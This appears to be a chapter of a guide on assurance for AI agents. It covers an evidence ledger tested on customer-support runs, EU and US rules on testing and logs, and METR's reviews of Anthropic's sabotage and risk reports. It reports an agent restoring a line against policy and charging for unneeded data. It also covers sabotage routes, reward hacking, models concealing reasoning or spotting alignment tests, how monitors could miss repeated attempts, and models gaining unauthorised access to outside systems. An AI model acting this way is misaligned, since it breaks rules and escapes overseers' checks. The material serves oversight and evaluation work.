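### A ledger for evidence about agent runs

Different kinds of checks also establish different things, so their results can't simply be added together. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that keeps the results separate. ("Trajectory" is another word for trace.) Each entry lists a requirement, the deployment it applies to, the evidence, and how strong a conclusion that evidence supports.

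Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, provided customer support for a telecoms company. Another model played the customers. The table adds the methods one at a time.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't see | Runs flagged | Flagged so far by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Whether the run ended as the task required | How the agent got there | 231 | 231 |
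| Rule checker | Whether the agent broke any of 19 written rules | Rules nobody listed, and the agent's reasons | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own information supported its action | Whether a supported action was correct or allowed | 117 | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Whether a run in progress resembles earlier failures | Failures missing from its training labels | 183 | 407 |
| Gate | That a forbidden action can't go ahead | Duties to act, and what happens after a refusal | None (refused 30 actions) | 407 |

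In one run, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended but restored the line, against company policy. The outcome check gave it full marks because the task only required it to transfer the customer to a person. In another, the agent read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said there was plenty left, but then charged $2 for more data. This broke none of the listed rules, but the support check flagged it.

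Many of the breaches in the 407 flagged runs were procedural, such as skipping a diagnostic step, so the flagged runs don't amount to an 89% failure rate. Huang also used simplified versions of the methods. The runs therefore illustrate how the ledger works but don't measure each method's accuracy.

The outcome check and the warning monitor flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected if their verdicts had been independent. This agreement adds little confidence because Huang had trained the monitor on the outcome check's verdicts. That training also left the monitor with the outcome check's blind spot, so it caught none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after the contract had ended.

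### Why a result stays with its deployment

Huang replayed those 30 runs through a gate, which refused every forbidden restoration. The ledger now records that the original agent broke the rule and that the agent with the gate can't break it, provided that every request passes through the gate and the gate has the contract record.

Huang treats the agent with a gate as a new deployment and doesn't let evidence from one deployment count automatically towards another. The replay stopped at the refusal, so nobody knows what the agent would have done next. It might have apologised, tried another route or told the customer that the line was working. The original agent's clean record on other rules therefore doesn't establish that the gated agent would follow them. Someone can argue that a particular result carries over, but the assurance case needs to include that argument separately.

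The ledger gives each requirement one of three statuses:

- Established: the evidence is strong enough for the stated claim. The agent never broke seven of the 20 rules (the 19 in the table and one about formatting), but this covers only the recorded runs.
- Addressed but not established: a method can check the requirement, but the evidence falls short. The agent broke the other 13 rules at least once.
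- Unaddressed: no method in use can settle the question. One example is how often the agent would break the policy with real customers, since the recorded tasks are not a sample of real requests.

Even when no violations are observed, the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests if the runs aren't independent. The agent kept one rule in all 456 runs. If those runs were independent, the $3/n$ bound would put the violation rate below 0.66%. But they were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang counts tasks instead, which gives a bound of 2.6%.

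No method flagged the other 49 runs, but they may contain failures that none of the methods looks for. For instance, someone could mislead an agent by choosing which true facts it sees. Each fact would pass a check, and the agent's action would follow from those facts. The ledger can't list a requirement covering this kind of failure as missing until somebody thinks of it.

### Should confidence be a number?

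The best argument for stating confidence as a number is that it makes doubts easier to see than a verbal rating does. An assessor can call seven elements "well supported" without noticing that 90% confidence in each gives only 48% confidence in all seven, if they are independent. Numbers also make it possible to set a threshold in advance. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation should act only if its confidence in a decision, given the evidence, exceeds such a threshold. The paper also proposes that an independent party should be able to reconstruct how the evidence led to the confidence figure, but it leaves open how to calculate that figure.

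The objection to such calculations is that someone has to supply the inputs, and the result can make guesses look like measurements. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst, how likely various doubts about the cyber template were to prove justified. For the doubt that developers have little incentive to shut a system down, the average answer was 67%. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar figures, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. The method had also done well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. But 50 copies of one model are much less independent than 50 separate experts, and they could agree closely on a wrong number. Barrett and colleagues would use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

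Most safety practitioners seem unconvinced by numerical confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of it and one had a positive view. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, which Barrett and colleagues cite, found that some proposed methods for quantifying confidence could give implausible results and that their supporters had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

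One alternative is to count defeaters. A case with ten known defeaters, eight of them resolved, would score 8|10. This avoids invented probabilities, but it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight. It could also reward a team for not looking for defeaters, since a case with only two, both resolved, would get a perfect score. Another option is to describe the strength of evidence in words. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used categories such as "weak confirmation" because they considered numerical inputs too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another.

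Assessors can resolve much of the dispute by separating measured rates from degrees of belief. The shop's bound of 0.1% on unauthorised refunds comes from counting trials, and anyone can check the calculation, but no such count supports a number for the doubt about whether simulated customers resemble real ones. If the shop multiplied the two together, readers could no longer tell which part it had measured. It would do better to put the 0.1% in the claim itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for probabilities of this kind, and list the other doubts beside it with the name of whoever accepted each one. It could still use rough numbers privately to see which doubt matters most.

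When the evidence can't justify enough confidence, an organisation can also make a less risky decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 in a role-play about a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted to adopt an AI model. They couldn't make a case for general use, so they limited the model to writing code for products and added controls. They had too little evidence that these controls would work and never got as far as estimating confidence. They ended up asking whether to pay for better controls and more evidence, instead of whether to deploy the agent. The refund shop could similarly let the agent pay only small refunds on its own until the shop has resolved the main doubts.

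## What do laws and standards require?

The shop can largely decide for itself how much evidence is enough for the refund agent. The EU AI Act's detailed rules on testing and records apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring but not customer refunds.

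Suppose the shop also buys a hiring agent, which reads job applications, ranks the applicants and drafts rejections for a manager to approve. This agent would be high-risk under the Act, which calls its developer the provider and the shop the deployer, and gives each its own duties.

### When the EU's rules start to apply

Neither company has to meet those duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. Guides written before the change may still give the old dates. Most of the Act's other rules already apply.

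One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, so it doesn't have to work out alone what an adequate log looks like. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

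Some agents will be exempt for longer. If the provider puts the hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption is easier to apply to a machine that stays the same for years than to an agent whose model or tools may change every few months. Someone has to decide whether each change is significant, and the provider has an incentive to say it isn't. A regulator could not check that decision without a dated record of the changes.

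### Testing and technical documentation

The current text of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life (*Article 9*). The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it can't eliminate. Safety engineers recommend the same order. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

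For the hiring agent, the provider might measure how often the agent puts a qualified applicant in the group it proposes to reject, and set a limit of 2%. Article 9 requires the provider to choose the limit before testing, but doesn't specify whether 2% is low enough or who should judge. It also doesn't mention confidence bounds. A provider could try to pass with 50 test applications and no failures, although that result supports an upper bound of only about 6%, not 2%.

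Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The most useful items for someone checking the evidence are:

- the system's version, its relation to earlier versions and the changes made during its life
- the test procedures, test data and metrics, with an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
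- the risk management system, the human oversight measures and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

To explain its metrics properly, a provider would have to address validity. The file also has something like a top claim, that the system complies with the Act. But neither Article 11 nor Annex IV requires an argument that links each claim to its evidence, or a search for defeaters. A provider could describe the risks in one chapter and the test results in another, leaving the reader to match them. Kelly criticised industrial safety cases for this in 2003. A provider that already had a good assurance case could reuse much of it in the file, but a complete file wouldn't amount to an assurance case.

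Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. Under Article 18, all providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The hiring agent's provider probably buys its model from another company, and may not know when that model changes. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaching this duty. The provider could use the agreement to get advance notice of model updates.

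### A log for one job application

Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The log must include events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in day-to-day operation. Only certain biometric systems have a fixed list of minimum fields, which includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result, so the hiring agent's provider has to decide which events are relevant.

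*Article 26* requires the shop, as the deployer, to monitor the agent and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the agent's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the same minimum for providers. Both articles cover only logs that the company controls. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

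The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* connects the purposes in Article 12 to ordinary engineering records, such as a log of each model call, dataset versions and an identifier for the process that produced the model. If the hiring agent ranks an applicant 212th and a manager approves the rejection, a reasonable log might contain the records below.

| What the shop stores | How it serves the logging duty | What an auditor still wouldn't know |
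|---|---|---|
| Run number, start time and end time | Lets staff find and reconstruct the run | Whether other runs are missing from the log |
| Versions of the model, harness and ranking instructions | Reveals modifications | Whether anyone tested this combination |
| The application and everything else the agent read | Helps trace an input that causes bad behaviour | Which part of the application led to the low rank |
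| Tool calls, results and errors | Reveals faults | Whether the information the tools returned was true |
| The rank and the draft rejection | Shows whether rankings drift over time | Whether the applicant was qualified |
| The manager's name, approval and time of approval | Shows that a person was involved | Whether the manager read the application or had the power to overrule the agent |

The last row matters most for human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions aren't enough for compliance when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes that companies also record when authority passes between a person and the system, whether the system's actual role matches its official one, and who was responsible for the final decision. If the manager approved all 300 rejections in four minutes, the agent was in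 effect making the decisions, whatever its official role.

That argument goes further than the text of Article 12, which requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without giving further detail. The proposal's examples are an invented hiring process and Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. They illustrate the gap but don't show that the extra fields would have prevented the harm.

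Article 26 gives the shop another reason to record more about the manager, because it requires the shop to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, and what happened when the agent behaved abnormally.

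Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering either, so an ordinary file that the shop's staff can edit might satisfy its wording. Because the duties to keep logs depend on who controls the logs, a shop that uses a hosted agent may hold little more than the rankings and approvals. It should use its contract to secure access to the vendor's logs.

Six months can also be too short. If the manager rejects the applicant on 3 March and the applicant complains in October, a shop that keeps the log only for the minimum period will have deleted it. The shop should find out how long a rejected applicant has to bring a claim and keep the log at least that long.

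### Keeping logs while limiting personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies alongside the AI Act. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which conflicts with an auditor's wish for complete records. A log of job applications, for example, contains a lot of information about people who were not hired.

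datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data. If an applicant asked for deletion after two months, the shop could probably keep the required log entries, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. After six months, the shop would need another reason, such as a possible legal claim.

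This doesn't settle every case, because each law has an exception that can point to the other. The GDPR makes an exception where another law requires the data, while the AI Act's minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. An applicant could also accept that the shop must log the event but object to its keeping the whole CV, since Article 12 requires a record of relevant events but not of every word the agent read.

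The shop can reduce the conflict by storing CVs outside the log with their own deletion dates, as in the design for erasing data without breaking a hash chain. But once it deletes the CVs, it loses the evidence for whether a ranking was fair.

This problem is harder when testing for discrimination. To find out whether the agent disadvantages disabled applicants, the provider may need to know which applicants are disabled, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. The 2026 amendments let providers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The provider can't let other parties access the data, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

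The signed test report has to be kept for ten years, so a later reviewer may have a discrimination rate but no data to recalculate it from. Before deleting the data, the provider could partly solve this by running an outside reviewer's script and returning only the totals. The reviewer would still have to trust that the provider had used the right data.

### Rules for developers of the most capable models

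The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the underlying general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet them. According to the European Parliament, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

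The code's safety chapter is for developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". It asks them to write a framework for managing these risks and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report covers the model's evaluations and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, ranging from two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

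Of the rules covered here, the code's reporting requirement comes closest to requiring a safety case. The developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and identify foreseeable conditions (in effect, defeaters) under which the justification would no longer hold. However, the code doesn't prescribe a claim tree or any other structure, and the public may see only a summary.

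California and New York require policies and reports but not a structured assurance case. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds and choose safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a published framework more binding than a voluntary promise.

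New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws now define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendments also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

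New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish risk management documents, follow them, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must also register with the state by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state opened registration in November 2026 and that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the requirements could become more specific.

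The shop could read its model supplier's published framework before choosing a model. It might learn how the supplier tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it would learn almost nothing about whether the refund agent splits refunds.

### Voluntary standards

The shop could also follow a standard voluntarily, or a customer could make one a condition of a contract. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and document their test sets, metrics and tools. They also record the risks they can't or won't measure, which would give the shop a start on the register of unknowns that Dykstra recommends. Under "manage", they decide whether to go ahead. NIST leaves the thresholds to them and doesn't require a structured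 argument.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems. It covers what a logging system should be able to do and how to organise the information about each event, and companies are meant to use it together with risk management. European standards bodies have been working on adopting it for the AI Act, where it could make the vague logging duty in Article 12 more specific. Harmonised standards are optional, but under Annex IV a provider that doesn't use one must describe in detail how it meets the requirements instead.

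AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It calls for companies to log their agents' actions and, at least every three months, to have outsiders test for problems such as prompt injection, made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. An independent auditor checks compliance before a company receives a certificate. The standard's developer also works on insurance for AI agents, so it has a reason to care about real losses, but it also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to get certified.

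If the refund agent's vendor had an AIUC-1 certificate, the shop would know that outsiders had tested the agent within the past few months. The shop should still ask for the test reports, because the vendor may have updated the model since the tests, and a general test of tool calls may not have included a customer asking for two refunds on one order.

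## What have outside reviewers found in published cases?

Companies that develop the models behind AI agents have been slow to share their assurance cases and logs with outside reviewers. Since 2025, though, Anthropic has published written arguments about the risks from its own models and let METR, the nonprofit that estimates time horizons, review them. Anthropic calls these documents risk reports. Like safety cases, they have a main conclusion, supporting claims and evidence. METR has agreed every time that the risk was low, but has often doubted that Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this.

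### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this "sabotage risk" was very low but not completely negligible. They examined nine ways it could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers. Three claims about Claude Opus 4 weighed against all nine:

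- It is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments and the last is a trustworthiness argument. The evidence included capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour and observations of models already in use.

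METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and asked Anthropic's staff follow-up questions. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own verdict would depend on. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning, since a model penalised for this could stop mentioning its bad intentions while keeping them.

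Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee, a volunteer, whose account was consistent with the checklist.

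METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about deception that needs no written plan. Anthropic argued that a model with hidden motives would probably reveal them somewhere in its reasoning. METR replied that training might teach a model to misbehave almost by instinct. It was especially unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence on reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When Anthropic trained against the hacks it caught, detected hacks in the model's code and detected mentions of hacking in its reasoning declined at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR didn't think anyone knew what rates to expect in that case.

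METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. Its final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, and it thought none of them changed the conclusion. Anthropic's redactions were small and marked in the text, and METR considered them reasonable. The redactions that mattered most to its verdict removed estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR saw those estimates but couldn't verify them directly.

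### An incident nobody knew about

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that reached a similar conclusion. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again used an unredacted copy and other internal material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

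METR's main doubt was about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Opus 4.6 might have recognised those tests and behaved better in them. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it could have missed more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

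That reassurance now looks weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, before METR's review, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic had found the other three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company came across that set while assembling records to share with METR.

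METR's statement was about public use, so the January incident doesn't make it false. But METR treated the absence of known incidents as evidence, and that evidence is only as strong as the search for incidents. After the discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about, which is much stronger evidence than the earlier absence of known incidents.

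### A conclusion that was right but unsupported

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research and development, the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe by doing scientific work, including AI research, with little human help. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Most of its tests of autonomous research had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model could.

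METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several problems with that result:

- The answers were too coarse. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.
- The framing pointed towards a low answer. The form told participants that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
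- Anthropic questioned only some people again. Five participants initially gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, but didn't follow up with those whose answers implied a low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of these exchanges.
- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic counted this person with those who had.
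- People are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. METR had learned this from its own randomised trials with software developers.

Correcting the miscounted answer changes the result only from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 16, but this kind of mistake is serious in an assurance case because it counted a missing answer as favourable.

The coarse answer options were a more serious problem. Participants would all choose the lowest option whether they privately put the chance of a model that can replace junior researchers at 1% or at 40%. The survey result can't distinguish between these cases, and a 40% chance is far from "very low".

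METR found gaps in the argument as well. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before research in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even if people still chose the direction.

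METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. In its table of verdicts, METR marked Anthropic's main conclusion "Agree" for agreement and "Significant issue(s)" for analytical rigour.

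Whether a claim is true depends on what the model can do, but a case supports the claim only if its evidence would have come out differently had the claim been false. A company that repeated the survey with a more dangerous model could easily get the same reassuring answer, so the survey is weak evidence for the claim even if the claim is true.

The evidence that persuaded METR also came too late to inform the decision to release the model, because it depended on months of public use. Such evidence is never available for a model that a company uses only internally, like the one Anthropic had to assess in its next report.

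METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that either includes an option such as "<1% chance" or lets respondents choose their own percentage. It published two versions of its review and advises readers to use the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. The second version removes the complaint about the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. Publishing only that version would have hidden that an outsider had found the mistake.

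### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. The part on misalignment has eight numbered claims and the most explicit structure of any case in the series.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably have no strong ability to undermine oversight secretly |
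| 2 | The kinds of misalignment already seen would cause little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects most situations and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular situations would cause little expected harm |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in Claim 3 |
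| 7 | The list of ways to cause a catastrophe is good enough |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Claims 2 to 6 fit together as a calculation. For each kind of misalignment $k$ (known, unnoticed and widespread, or unnoticed and limited to some situations), the risk is roughly

$$\text{risk}_k = P(\text{misalignment exists})\times(\text{harm if unchecked})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

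Anthropic has seen examples of known misalignment, so the first factor is high and the argument must rely on the other two. For unnoticed, widespread misalignment, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment probably doesn't exist.

Several of the other claims depend on Claim 1, although it isn't a factor in this calculation. If models could hide misbehaviour well, Anthropic would learn little from not having seen any. Claim 3 would lose much of its support, and the monitoring behind Claim 5 would be less likely to work. These claims could therefore fail for the same reason, as could the two refund checks with the same grader.

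Claim 5 shows how the argument gets down to evidence. Anthropic divides it by type of threat. Claim 5.1 covers reversible harm from models that its own staff use, and rests on four steps:

1. A model that tried to cause harm would probably have to try several times.
2. Many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. The monitoring would probably catch at least one of them.
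4. Having caught one, Anthropic could probably prevent the catastrophe.

The evidence for the third step is an automated system that reviews records of the models' actions, and tests of how well that system works. Much of the review happens after the models act, so it is most useful against harm that people can still undo. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats in Claim 5.3.

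Some invented numbers illustrate what the steps contribute. Let $m$ be the probability that an attempt takes place under monitoring, $d$ the probability that the monitoring then catches it, and $k$ the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-md)^k.$$

With $m=0.8$ and $d=0.5$, Anthropic would catch a single attempt 40% of the time and at least one of five attempts 92% of the time. Most of the confidence would come from the assumption that the model tries repeatedly. But if the monitoring always missed one method, a model could use that method five times with no chance of being caught.

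A reviewer would therefore want to know which attempts Anthropic used to test its monitoring. In the 2025 review, METR recommended testing it on models engineers had deliberately made misaligned, or on incidents that people had found. The January incident shows that a search everyone believes is complete can leave out a whole set of records, which is a problem with $m$. It doesn't directly measure $d$, because it took place in a test and a separate search missed it later.

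Anthropic also had Claude review its argument and included that review. This may catch errors in the reasoning, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, because it is from the same family as the models being assessed.

### A higher rating and an eleven-month gap

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could plausibly still support "very low". The change seems to reflect growing doubt about the argument more than any single discovery about the models. Claim 3, for example, rested partly on experiments in which engineers trained models to misbehave. The misbehaviour was obvious, and Anthropic thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything so extreme. It became less sure of this after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It also hadn't yet reviewed the records of an incident in which Mythos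 5 acted without authorisation during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

METR had criticised the same kind of evidence in its 2025 review. It thought catching broad, easily triggered misbehaviour in a specially trained model was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rare or subtle misbehaviour.

Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reading of the report. Because of the gap, it retroactively changed a second rating, raising the one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Neither this rating nor the one for misalignment went above "low".

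Any argument that depended on full coverage from that classifier was unsound for eleven months, and nobody could have seen this by reading the argument. A simple automatic test could have revealed the problem within a day. Anthropic could regularly send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request to every product the classifier was supposed to cover, and a missing alarm would show that something was wrong. Most of the tests in the Copilot example had the same purpose.

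The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of Anthropic's reports at first but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming information it didn't have to. He assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst of it, which a reader of the public report can't check.

### More access, less to show for it

METR reviewed the August report in two parts, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the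 review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

METR had far more information for the section on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It didn't get to try the unreleased models, and didn't ask to.

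*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with a private version that had a different emphasis. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In public it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version its central estimate was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

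In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. As with the shop's limit on unauthorised refunds, an estimate just under the threshold wasn't enough, because Anthropic's own plausible range extended above it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The benchmark evidence gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was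 responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The staff's 12-fold figure and METR's twofold estimate measure different things, but the gap between them is another reason not to rest a case on employees' impressions.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say when a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

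In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

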